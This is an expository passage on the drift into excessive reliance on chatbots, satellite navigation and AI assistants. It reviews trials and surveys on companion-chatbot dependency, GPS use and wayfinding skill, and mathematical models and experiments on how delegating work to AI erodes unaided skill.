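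At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they came to like the cold ones better. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the warm versions. This resembles the way a person can come to want a drug more while enjoying it less, though the changes were small. The warm versions were no more helpful than the cold ones, and this didn't change over the month. So the pleasure of a chatbot's company faded much more than its usefulness.

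Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time but wanted it more, which they classed as showing signs of dependency. Some people would fit this pattern by chance, since ratings drift up and down. Comparing versions is more informative, and suggests that about one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one.

In the second part of the model, heavy use spoils the alternatives, which for a companion chatbot would mostly mean other people's company. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, looked for this effect in a four-week trial with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. Those who spent more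 time with it each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end, after adjusting for their levels at the start.

That is what the model predicts, but the trial did not randomly assign how long people talked. A person going through a bad month might both see fewer friends and talk longer to ChatGPT. There was also no comparison group without a chatbot. Much of the use was assigned. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum, and were paid $100 for taking part, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

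Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and found no measurable effect of the warm versions on loneliness, social connection or emotional health after a month. People who discussed their feelings with the chatbot had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional talks were a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. So the evidence that chatbots make other sources of companionship worse is weak, at least over a few weeks of light use. At work, the equivalent would be a decline in unaided skill, which separate trials examine.

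Neither trial tested the third part of the model, that people judge each use separately. Neither asked people to compare whole months at different levels of use, or checked whether seeing the total changed what they did. Accounts by people who consider themselves addicted offer some clues. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums and found three types of self-described addiction, which involved escapist role-play, companionship, and endless pursuit of information. In general, users were hooked by getting exactly what they wanted with almost no effort. When each use takes so little effort, it is easy never to consider the total.

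Many heavy users have considered it, though. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that teenagers who wrote about Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, were often worried about their use and about relapsing. Some had stopped for days or weeks and come back, and attempts to quit tended to fail when their mood worsened. Returning to an unwanted habit in a bad mood fits Bernheim and Rangel's theory better than the idea that users fail to notice where the habit is leading.

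Evidence on how many people cut back successfully is thin. In the teenagers' study, 36 posts (11%) asked for advice on quitting. Reddit posts can show that some people struggle, but not how common this is, because people who quit easily have little reason to write. Surveys cover broader groups. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) reviews a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, in which 65.8% reported failed attempts to use chatbots less. It also reports a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% met the researchers' criteria for AI dependence at first and 24% did a semester later. About a quarter of the original 5,057 participants had dropped out by then, which could account for some of the rise.

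Nobody can yet say whether most chatbot users will eventually quit, as most drug users in Heyman's data did, because ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022. Heyman thought that the much lower quitting rate for alcohol had a lot to do with how easy alcohol is to get, and a chatbot is easier to get than a drink. But Shen and colleagues found hints that replacing the chatbot with another activity helped people addicted to role-play more than people with other types of chatbot addiction, as one would expect from Heyman's case of the rewarding alternative.

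### Does the word "addiction" fit?

Some researchers think the surveys mostly relabel ordinary use. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) point out that at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction" copy the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that calling a behavior addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and trouble functioning in daily life, and that chatbot research lacks such evidence. They compare worries about chatbot addiction to earlier moral panics about new technology, and warn of unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

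The wording of the scales lends them some support. In *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI dependency* (2026), people rated how far they agreed that they get frustrated or irritable when they cannot use generative AI. An accountant whose spreadsheet program has crashed could agree with a similar statement about spreadsheets. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), a review of 37 studies of problems with AI use, also found that researchers often used "addiction", "dependence" and "overreliance" interchangeably, which made it unclear what they were measuring. Almost all the studies were surveys, most of them taken at a single point in time, so they could not show whether chatbot use caused the loneliness and depression associated with it.

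Others answer that waiting for a settled diagnosis is risky. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) accept that AI addiction is not a formal diagnosis and that nobody knows how widespread it is, but they argue that AI developers and researchers neglect it. Their keyword search of roughly 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 found two on addiction. They propose that chatbots should encourage people to disengage, but doubt that companies will do this unprompted, because they have no apparent financial reason to. Shen and colleagues present Reddit users' accounts of conflict and relapse as evidence of the harms that critics say are missing. These accounts make it hard to deny that some people are in trouble, but they come from people who had already described their own use as a problem.

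The primrose path does not depend on who is right about the diagnosis. Heyman argues that ordinary choice can produce excess without any underlying disease, so a person could follow the path without craving, distress or a high score on a scale. A user might also be irritated only because a good tool was unavailable for the afternoon. A score on one of these scales therefore does not show whether someone is on the path.

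### An option that keeps improving

Developers keep releasing more capable AI models, so a person whose use of AI rises each year may be responding sensibly to a better product. That is rarely a plausible defense of heavier drinking, because brandy does not improve from year to year.

The part of the model about declining value therefore seems not to fit practical tasks. Suppose an AI assistant is worth 60 however much a person uses it, while working without it is worth 40 at first and loses value with disuse, as in the table. Using the assistant for everything then gives an average of 60, the best possible result. The decline of the alternative doesn't lower this average, because the person never has to work without the assistant. This becomes a trap only if the person still needs the lost ability, for example because the assistant is sometimes unavailable or works well only for someone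 who can spot its mistakes.

Companion chatbots are closer to the drug, because their pleasures do seem to fade. Improving such a product can leave its users worse off. Suppose a new version of the drug in the table is worth 10 points more at every level of use and does the same damage to the alternative. The ideal share rises from 18% to 28%, and the average at that share rises from 41.6 to 43.9. But a person who judges choice by choice now goes to 100%, and their average falls from 22.4 to 18, because the drug remains the better immediate choice for longer while the alternative keeps declining.

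Something like this could happen with AI companions if the alternatives to them lose value, which the trials have not shown. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. In their trial, people became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, and the typical 2025 model was already more than halfway from neutral to that level of warmth.

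## Satellite navigation and the loss of wayfinding

The chatbot trials lasted four weeks, which gives a skill little time to fade. Drivers have been following directions from satellite navigation for about two decades, long enough for researchers to study what happens to people's ability to find their own way. Researchers usually call the devices GPS, after the American Global Positioning System, whose satellites let a receiver calculate its position.

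### From strange cities to the drive to work

A driver might first use a navigation app in an unfamiliar city, where the alternative is a paper map. It works, so the driver uses it again for a wedding two counties away. Months later the driver leaves it on for the commute, a route they know by heart, because the app shows traffic jams they can't see.

No survey seems to have followed the same drivers through these steps, but some include people at different steps. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2021 survey of 895 drivers aged 65 or over, 82% of whom used satellite navigation. The researchers grouped these users by the situation in which they relied on it most. About 4% used it only when lost, 6% kept it as a backup in case they forgot a planned route, and 7% used it to find a new way to a familiar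 place. Another 72% followed it all the way to new destinations, and 12% followed it all the way along routes they already knew.

The Texas A&M Transportation Institute found that 70% of Texans it surveyed in 2016 had recently used a navigation app, up from 51% two years earlier. It also reported that use of these apps for daily travel planning was growing faster than smartphone and internet use.

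It is harder to say how much drivers use satellite navigation day to day. The closest measure of delegation here is the share of trips on which a driver uses the device. In a survey of 1,601 drivers by the RAC, a British motoring organization, 8% said they used a sat-nav on every journey and 30% on most (Bodyshop Magazine, *Sat-navs raise risk of head-on collision for 10% of drivers*). But a survey for the car-finance firm Carmoola put the share using one for most trips, including short ones, at 90% (Visavadia, 2026, *Drivers ditch road signs for sat navs as young motorists struggle*). The two figures cannot both be right for British drivers as a whole, and neither comes from records of actual trips.

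There is also good evidence that many people do not hand over their daily routes to GPS. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, asked 249 people, mostly students, how often they used different functions. They most often used GPS to check arrival times and traffic, which delegates very little if they then drive their usual way. Turn-by-turn directions were less common. People used every function less as a route became more familiar, even if they had a poor sense of direction. A smaller study, *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended* (2019), recorded the trips of 17 drivers who were always online and found that they mostly did not use or follow recommended routes on daily commutes.

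### What people remember of a route

Satellite navigation most clearly affects what people learn about the route they are traveling. In 2008, Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had three groups walk six routes. One group used a GPS device, another used paper maps, and the third walked unaided after an experimenter had guided them along each route once. At each destination, everyone pointed back toward the start and drew the shape of the route. The GPS group did worse at both tasks than the group that had been guided, and also compared badly with the group that used paper maps.

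The comparison with direct experience favored the unaided walkers, who had already seen each route. The comparison with the map is more informative, though the researchers gave several reasons for the result that have little to do with delegation. As the British Psychological Society summarized them, people were less used to the technology, the small screen could not always show their location and destination at once, and they had to look down from the street to use it. Phones have since solved some of these problems. Spoken directions may have made the last one less important, but in a driving-simulator experiment that Topete and colleagues describe, spoken turn-by-turn directions also left people worse at recognizing scenes and slower at retracing the route.

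Having to choose the route seems to help people remember the scenery. In *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding*, people whose tool showed them the route followed it, and remembered the scenery less well than people who had to plan their own route with a paper map.

Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, compared people's brain activity when they found their own way and when they followed instructions. They taught 24 people the streets of Soho in London, partly on a two-hour walking tour, and scanned them the next day while they watched ten films of routes through the area. In five films, people had to work out the shortest way to a destination and press a button before each junction to give their choice. In the other five, the screen told them which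 button to press. When people were finding their own way, activity in part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, rose and fell with the number of streets leading on from each new street they entered. The researchers found no such relationship when people were following instructions.

So a person who is told where to turn may not be calling other routes to mind. But nobody in the scanner used a navigation device, and the researchers had excluded volunteers who rated their sense of direction well below average. An hour of following instructions also can't show whether the hippocampus responds differently the next time someone navigates alone.

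### Does the ability itself decline?

To study the effects of long-term GPS use, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, estimated the lifetime hours of GPS use of 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and then tested them. In one test, the driver stood at the center of a virtual maze with 12 paths, surrounded by landmarks such as pyramids and a pond. The paths appeared in six neighboring pairs, and the driver learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently without moving the objects. A driver who had memorized "go left at the pyramids" would now make mistakes, while one who had learned where each path lay in relation to the landmarks would still find the objects.

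Drivers who had used GPS for more hours did worse on the first trial after the change. In a second maze, they noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. The correlations were between about −0.2 and −0.26. A correlation of −0.22 means that GPS hours account for about 5% of the differences in people's results.

About three years later, the researchers were able to retest 13 of the 50. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some measures, with correlations of −0.52 for map drawing and −0.68 for the second trial in the rearranged maze. These correlations are large but imprecise because the group was so small, and the plausible range for the second ran from −0.91 to −0.10. Hours of GPS use showed a clear relationship with only three of the 11 measures. Dahmani and Bohbot warned against drawing strong conclusions.

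A larger study, *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), tested 817 Americans with Sea Hero Quest, a phone game in which the player studies a map, closes it and steers a boat to a series of targets. Performance in the game predicts how well people find their way in real places. People who relied more on GPS did not take longer routes, and the sample was large enough to have a 98% chance of detecting even a small effect.

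The newest meta-analysis has similar findings. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS Use and Navigation Ability*, reviewed 23 studies, pooled the results of 18 and judged 69% to be at high risk of bias. People who used GPS more knew their surroundings less well and rated their own sense of direction lower, but both links were very weak, as Hedrih (2024) noted in *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*. The analysis found no significant link between GPS use and how well people got from one place to another.

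These results are consistent if satellite navigation mostly stops people from learning particular places and does much less harm to their general ability to navigate. A driver who has followed directions around a city for five years may know it badly but still be able to learn it in a few weeks. That would be less serious than losing the skill, and easier to repair, though nobody has tested how quickly long-term users catch up.

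### Which came first?

People who navigate badly have more reason to buy a navigation device. *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* cites evidence that anxiety about finding the way leads people to rely on GPS more. In the study by Topete and colleagues, people who felt more dependent on GPS tended to rate their sense of direction lower (a correlation of −0.56). Sixty-one of the participants also learned the layout of a virtual campus, and the more dependent ones tended to do worse (−0.34). Both correlations would appear in a survey taken at one moment even if GPS had never harmed anyone's ability to navigate.

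Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule out the possibility that poor navigators had turned to GPS to compensate. They reasoned that heavy users would then rate their own sense of direction lower, but heavy users did not. However, drivers who rated their sense of direction higher made more mistakes in the rearranged maze, and the ratings were unrelated to performance in the other maze. The ratings therefore can't show that heavy and light users started out with the same ability.

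Other evidence has similar gaps. Ishikawa reported in 2018 that people who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently, regardless of their self-rated sense of direction and scores on other spatial tests. But Topete and colleagues note that the navigation test had only three trials. Ying, Dong and Fabrikant (2024), in *How Do In-Car Navigation Aids Impair Expert Navigators’ Spatial Learning Ability?*, studied 24 experienced taxi drivers, who should have started with more skill than most people. While watching a drive through an unfamiliar city, drivers who depended more on navigation aids looked at much the same things as the others but had more trouble memorizing them, and they did worse on tests afterward. But weaker memory may have led some drivers to depend on the aids in the first place.

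Topete and colleagues think both explanations may be true at once, with unsure navigators using GPS, practicing less and becoming less sure. To separate the two, researchers would have to randomly assign people to drive with or without directions for months and test them before and after. The question was still open in June 2026. A yearlong study of whether GPS makes troops less observant will use virtual reality to compare what people notice and recall with and without navigation aids (Seck, 2026, *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?*).

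### Does it pay to know the way?

Part of this resembles melioration. Following directions saves the driver a few minutes and some thought on the same trip. The harm is an internality. The driver learns less about the streets, so doing without the device is harder next week and the device becomes more attractive by comparison. Topete's students used GPS less as places became familiar, which should limit reliance on it. But if people who follow directions learn a place more slowly, as Ishikawa's walkers did, using the device also weakens that limit.

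Unlike a drug, though, the device works as well for someone who has used it a thousand times as for a beginner. The driver pays for the lost knowledge only on trips where they need it. Suppose a commute takes 33 minutes for a driver who knows the streets and 30 for one who follows the device around the jams. Suppose also that the follower, having learned nothing, takes 53 minutes whenever the device fails. If it fails on a share *p* of trips, the follower's average is

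30(1 − *p*) + 53*p* = 30 + 23*p* minutes.

That stays below 33 unless the device fails on more than 13% of trips, or about one in eight. If it fails only once in a thousand trips, each failure would have to add about 50 hours before the habit lost the driver time overall. So for most commuters the later loss is smaller than the present gain, and following the device is not a trap in the sense of the Harvard game.

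Where getting lost is dangerous, a single GPS failure could outweigh years of saved minutes. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of the Inuit in northern Canada, who traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrifts and stars. The straight line on a GPS screen is rarely the best route there because it ignores safety, and a traveler who relies too heavily on the device can die if it breaks down.

Commuters also need their own knowledge to notice bad directions, which are more common than breakdowns. In the RAC survey, 11% of drivers said that a sat-nav had sent them the wrong way down a one-way street, and 52% said that theirs had failed to warn them of jams. According to TaxiPoint, 89% of sat-nav users sometimes ignore the directions, but they can do that sensibly only if they know something about the area. Drivers who know no other route have to follow a sat-nav even when it diverts them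 onto country lanes. In a survey by the road-safety charity IAM RoadSmart, 42% of drivers said that this had happened to them in the middle of a journey, as Road Safety GB's *Congestion and sat-navs diverting drivers onto higher-risk roads* (2026) reported.

### What people gain

But navigation devices also let people go to places they would otherwise avoid. In the study by Morrissey and colleagues, older drivers who used them typically drove about 6,900 miles a year, compared with 5,500 for those who did not, and went farther from home. Among drivers who scored lower on a test of orientation, users also drove more than non-users. People with a poor sense of direction tend to drive less as they age, so the devices could give them more independence.

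Some of the causation must run the other way, since people who drive a lot have more use for a sat-nav. But the study gives little support to the idea that the heaviest users have lost the most wayfinding ability. The 12% who followed directions even on familiar routes drove the farthest, about 8,500 miles a year, and did no worse on the tests of orientation. How often people used the device was not related to their scores on any objective test, only to how well they thought they could find their way.

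A few people never had a wayfinding skill to lose. *Some People Can Get Lost Even in Their Own Homes* (Öz, 2026) describes people whose sense of direction has never worked in the usual way, and who may not know which way to turn between the bedroom and the kitchen. For them, spoken directions outdoors are more like a pair of glasses than a habit that erodes a skill. Most people are somewhere in between, and a calculator is probably a fairer comparison for them.

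### When the signal fails

An outage would be the natural test of how much wayfinding skill people have lost, but no study seems to have compared how heavy and light users cope with one. In 2008 a commentator quoted in Nova's *GPS versus maps versus direct experience* predicted that users whose batteries died would be "instantly lost". The Carmoola survey asked drivers what they would do. According to Asianet Newsable's *Why Gen Z Can’t Navigate Without Google Maps Like Older Drivers*, 57% of drivers aged 55 to 64 expected to fall back on signs and familiar landmarks, against 44% of younger drivers, but the older drivers had learned to read road signs before satellite navigation was an option. A quarter of the younger drivers said they would stop and ask someone, which is also a good way to reach a destination.

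Deliberate interference with satellite signals has made navigation failures a more immediate risk, especially for aircraft and ships near conflicts. In spring 2024, Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month after interference made two of them turn back. The pilots still knew how to land without satellites, but the approach procedures at Tartu depended on the signal, so Finnair waited for the airport to introduce a procedure that did not. An organization can lose its alternative even when everyone in it keeps their skills, and restoring it takes equipment and paperwork as well as practice.

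### Do drivers regret it?

Nobody seems to have asked people who rely on satellite navigation whether they regret losing the ability to find their way without it. Surveys cover how often people use navigation, whether they trust it and how they would feel without it. The car marketplace Autotrader came closest, in a press release headed *One in ten Brits can't navigate their own town* (2026). Its survey found that 8.6% of drivers feel uncomfortable driving without a sat-nav, even on routes they know. That doesn't show that they can't find their way, or that they regret relying on a sat-nav. Some may wish they still knew the way, while others may never have thought about it.

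To test whether drivers endorse their reliance on sat-nav, researchers would have to show them how many of their trips they navigate with it, let them find out what they no longer know, perhaps by driving home from across town with the phone off, and then ask whether they want to change anything. Public policy has meanwhile moved toward sat-nav use. Since December 2017, learners in the UK have had to show in their practical driving test that they can use a sat-nav without being distracted, according to Motor Finance Online.

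## AI assistance and the decline of unaided skill

Studies of drivers could not settle whether satellite navigation weakens people's wayfinding or whether weak navigators rely on it more. If both are true, each effect reinforces the other. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, modeled such a loop mathematically for people who use AI. Their learner faces many similar tasks, such as homework problems or small programming jobs, and hands some of them to AI. Practice builds the learner's unaided skill, and delegation reduces it. The learner also delegates more whenever AI is currently doing better. This rule is melioration, although Huang and Vishnoi do not cite Herrnstein, and it makes theirs the formal model of AI use closest to the laboratory games.

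### Two equations

The learner's skill *s* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means flawless work, and the AI has a fixed skill *a* on the same scale. The learner's delegation level is *p*. Skill changes at the rate

*s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − *dps*].

Inside the square brackets, the learning term (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) multiplies the share of tasks the learner still does by how much the learner has left to learn. The forgetting term *dps* multiplies the share of delegated tasks by the skill there is to lose, and *d* sets the strength of the decay. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) slows all change when skill is near 0 or 1, which keeps skill within that range. Huang and Vishnoi chose this factor to make the mathematics work and do not claim that human learning takes exactly this form.

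The delegation level changes at the rate

*kp*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²].

Here (1 − *s*)² is the loss, or shortfall from perfect work, on a task the learner does alone, and (1 − *a*)² is the loss on a task the AI does. Delegation rises when the AI's loss is smaller, which makes the square brackets positive, and falls when the learner's loss is smaller. The number *k* sets how fast the learner adjusts. The equation omits the effect of today's delegation on later skill, so that effect is an internality.

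If a teacher fixes the delegation level *p*, only the skill equation matters, and skill settles at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + *dp*) whatever its starting value, where *d* is the decay strength. With *d* = 2, the value in the paper's main example, a learner who always delegates 30% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.54, and one who always delegates half ends up with 0.33.

When the learner adjusts the delegation level, two outcomes are stable. In one, skill reaches 1 and the learner delegates nothing. In the other, skill falls to 0 and the AI does everything. If the AI's skill is 0.5 and the decay strength is 2, the point that divides the two outcomes is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of 1/3. There the learner and the AI do equally well, so the learner has no reason to change the delegation level. Skill doesn't change either, because learning (2/3 × 1/2) and forgetting (2 × 1/3 × 1/2)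 both equal 1/3.

This balance is unstable. Slightly more delegation pushes skill below 0.5, so the AI outperforms the learner, who then delegates more. The balance point lies on a boundary that spans the whole range of skills, and less skilled learners cross it at lower levels of delegation. At a skill of 0.4, the boundary is at a delegation level of about 0.24.

### One learner's path

The paper's example starts just on the wrong side of the boundary, at a skill of 0.4 and a delegation level of 0.3. The learner's loss is 0.36 on tasks done alone and 0.25 on tasks the AI does, for a weighted average of 0.327, so the AI lowers the average loss from the start.

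Solving the equations numerically shows that a twin who starts with the same skill but never uses AI catches up with the AI user once the twin's skill reaches about 0.44, which is still below the AI's. The AI user's skill also rises at first, because they still do most tasks themselves, but it peaks at about 0.43 and then declines. By that point the AI is doing about 40% of the tasks, and its share is rising toward 100%. In the long run the twin's loss shrinks to zero, while the AI user's settles at 0.25.

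The AI user would have trouble noticing any of this. Their average loss starts at 0.327, stays around 0.3 for a long time and ends at 0.25, so their work always looks better than it did on the first day. Only a comparison with the twin, which real people don't have, would show what they had given up.

A small change at the start can reverse the outcome. If the learner begins by delegating 20% of tasks instead of 30%, their skill passes 0.5, they start to outperform the AI, and they delegate less and less. Huang and Vishnoi also consider a learner who assigns a penalty to each delegated task to reflect the value of staying in practice. In this example a penalty of 0.11 would be enough to make the AI look no better than the learner, since 0.25 plus 0.11 is 0.36. For a learner with a skill of 0.4, it would raise the starting delegation rate that separates the two outcomes from 24% to about 43%.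 But the learner would have to know that the penalty is needed and roughly how big it should be, and few players of the money machine worked out anything comparable.

### What better AI changes

A more capable AI makes the low-skill outcome easier to fall into but less harmful. The table shows both effects for a decay strength of 2. The middle column gives the delegation level at the dividing point, where the learner and the AI are equally skilled.

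| AI skill | Delegation level at the dividing point | Loss once the AI does every task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

When the AI's skill is 0.9, anyone whose own skill is 0.9 or lower and who starts by delegating as little as 6% of tasks ends up with no skill. The AI is more skilled than nearly everyone, so nearly everyone delegates more and more. A learner without AI also takes longer to catch up with such a capable system, so using AI seems worthwhile for longer. Yet a person who delegates everything to it loses only 0.01 compared with perfect work, against 0.25 when the AI's skill is 0.5. The person loses all their skill in both cases, and whether that matters depends on whether they will need it again.

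The comparison also makes AI look worse than it should, because every learner in the model who avoids it eventually becomes perfect. Most people stop improving well before that. Someone whose skill could never exceed 0.8 would have a loss of at least 0.04, so delegating everything to an AI with a skill of 0.9 would permanently improve their work.

Another strong assumption is that people learn nothing from the tasks they delegate. Huang and Vishnoi relax it in a variant where the learner also learns from the AI's answers. If this learning is as strong as forgetting, the low-skill outcome rises from 0 to half the AI's skill. The equations keep the same form if the AI is better at some tasks than others. Simulations of a learner with two separate skills also produced two outcomes with a boundary between them. Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted the model to people, so it shows that such a loop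 is possible but not how common it is. Their one numerical calibration uses invented data for four periods of 50 tasks each, to show how the model could be calibrated with real records.

### When people see the loss coming

The learner in that model never looks ahead. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) instead assumes that the person deciding how much to use AI knows exactly how it will affect skill. In its model, a worker's skill drifts toward their full potential multiplied by the share of work they do without AI, so an analyst who uses AI for half their work ends up at half their potential.

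If a tool helps novices and experts equally, a worker who accounts for all the consequences and discounts the future at 10% a year would use AI for an eighth of the work, under illustrative values close to the paper's. Output immediately rises by about 11%. As skill fades, output falls below its original level after about seven years and settles about 1.6% below it. The worker still prefers this path because the gains come before the losses.

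Someone who accepts that bargain is not meliorating, because they know about the later loss and have decided the benefit is worth it. In Caosun and Aral's model, workers who choose their own AI use in this way are never worse off overall than they would be without AI. They can be worse off when somebody else decides, which the paper calls the augmentation trap. In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 26%, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The worker's skill ends up 14% lower under the manager's policy, but the manager collects the extra output and leaves before the decline has run its course.

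Delegation can also hurt the employer, even when nobody's skill changes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who gets a task right 75% of the time and an AI that gets it right 65% of the time. With the paper's default values, a worker who counts the fatigue of doing the task as a loss of 3 units would gain 1.6 by delegating it unchecked, while the employer would lose 1.7.

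Caosun and Aral's result differs from Huang and Vishnoi's mainly because they make different assumptions about what people know. If workers foresee how using AI will affect their skill, the main danger comes from managers and deadlines; otherwise, workers' own choices can leave them worse off. Some evidence suggests that people misjudge even the immediate benefits of AI. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a large behavioral study in which tasks done with AI could feel shorter because they took less effort. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a learner who overestimates AI is more likely to end up in the low-skill outcome.

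### More models with tipping points

Caosun and Aral's model can also have a threshold in starting skill, if the AI's help depends little on the user's own ability. Novices then gain most from the tool, use it most and lose their skill, while experts barely use it and keep improving. With one set of values, workers who start below about a third of their potential lose their skill entirely, and the others reach their full potential. A slightly more impatient manager raises the threshold, so a worker who would have kept improving under their own policy can lose all their skill under the manager's.

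In other models, the damage outlasts the AI use that caused it. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which people maintain by exploring and making mistakes. If that ability falls low enough, it doesn't recover without help, even when AI use returns to zero, because rebuilding it takes mentors and routines that have also disappeared. With Battu's illustrative numbers, the threshold is about 5% of maximum ability. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, finds a similar effect in a population whose members imitate their more successful peers. A period of low AI prices can leave people relying on AI after prices have gone back up.

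More reliable AI may also make skills harder to keep. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that needs workers who can take over when AI fails. As failures become rarer, workers get less practice at handling them, so the firm has to involve workers more in everyday cases to maintain their skill.

The agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it looks, since all of them assume that practice builds skill and reliance erodes it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) instead lets AI strengthen or weaken each link between two human capacities that support each other, reasoning about new problems and stored knowledge. Before adding AI, the researchers set the starting values so that between the ages of 20 and 60 reasoning declines from 100 to 88 and knowledge rises from 100 to 105, roughly as in normal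 aging.

In one scenario, AI has a negative effect of 0.5 on reasoning, relative to the size of the corresponding effect without AI. If AI also strengthens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge by less than 0.5 on the same kind of scale, both reasoning and knowledge end up lower than without AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.95, knowledge rises but reasoning still falls. Above that, both rise. The outcome therefore depends on numbers that Jolakoski and colleagues varied because nobody has measured them. The model also contains no decision about how much to delegate, so unlike Huang and Vishnoi's model, it cannot represent melioration.

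### Taking the AI away

Randomized trials give the clearest evidence that people who have relied on AI do worse without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three, with 1,222 adults in the United States, for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, 354 people were given 15 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had preloaded it with each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the group that worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

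That trial's screening was flawed. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying, so more of them stayed in. Liu and colleagues repeated the trial with 667 people, screening them with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%. The AI group still skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. In a third trial, which tested 201 people on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

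People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so these trials probably measured missed practice and reduced effort more than lost skill. The people without AI had just worked through about a dozen problems, seeing the correct solution after each mistake. Missed practice is still part of Huang and Vishnoi's mechanism. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder and AI becomes more attractive next time. If so, this would be another internality, but the trials ended before participants could choose whether to use AI again.

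*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. According to the summary by Jolakoski and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did about 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but then scored 17% lower on a closed-book exam. A third group used a tutor with guardrails, designed to give hints without giving the answer. These students gained even more during practice and had no significant deficit on the exam. The guardrails apparently prevented the harm, but the large gain in practice did not lead to a comparable gain on the exam.

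The students were still learning, so their results show a failure to build skill. The best-known evidence for the loss of existing skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced AI and 22.4% afterward.

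A drop of six points is large, and it concerns real patients. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients before and after were different people, and other changes in the clinics during those months, such as the workload, could account for part of the drop. The study also cannot show whether the doctors had lost skill or had got used to the AI's help and paid less attention, which they could fix in a week.

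### How much weight the evidence can bear

The trials by Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after they lost access to the AI, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect might fade within hours. Some longer studies suggest that it can last. Caosun and Aral cite an experiment by André Barcaui in which students who had learned with ChatGPT remembered significantly less 45 days later than those who had learned without it. They also cite a yearlong study of cancer specialists, in which early gains from AI came with a gradual dulling of judgment that the researchers called "intuition rust".

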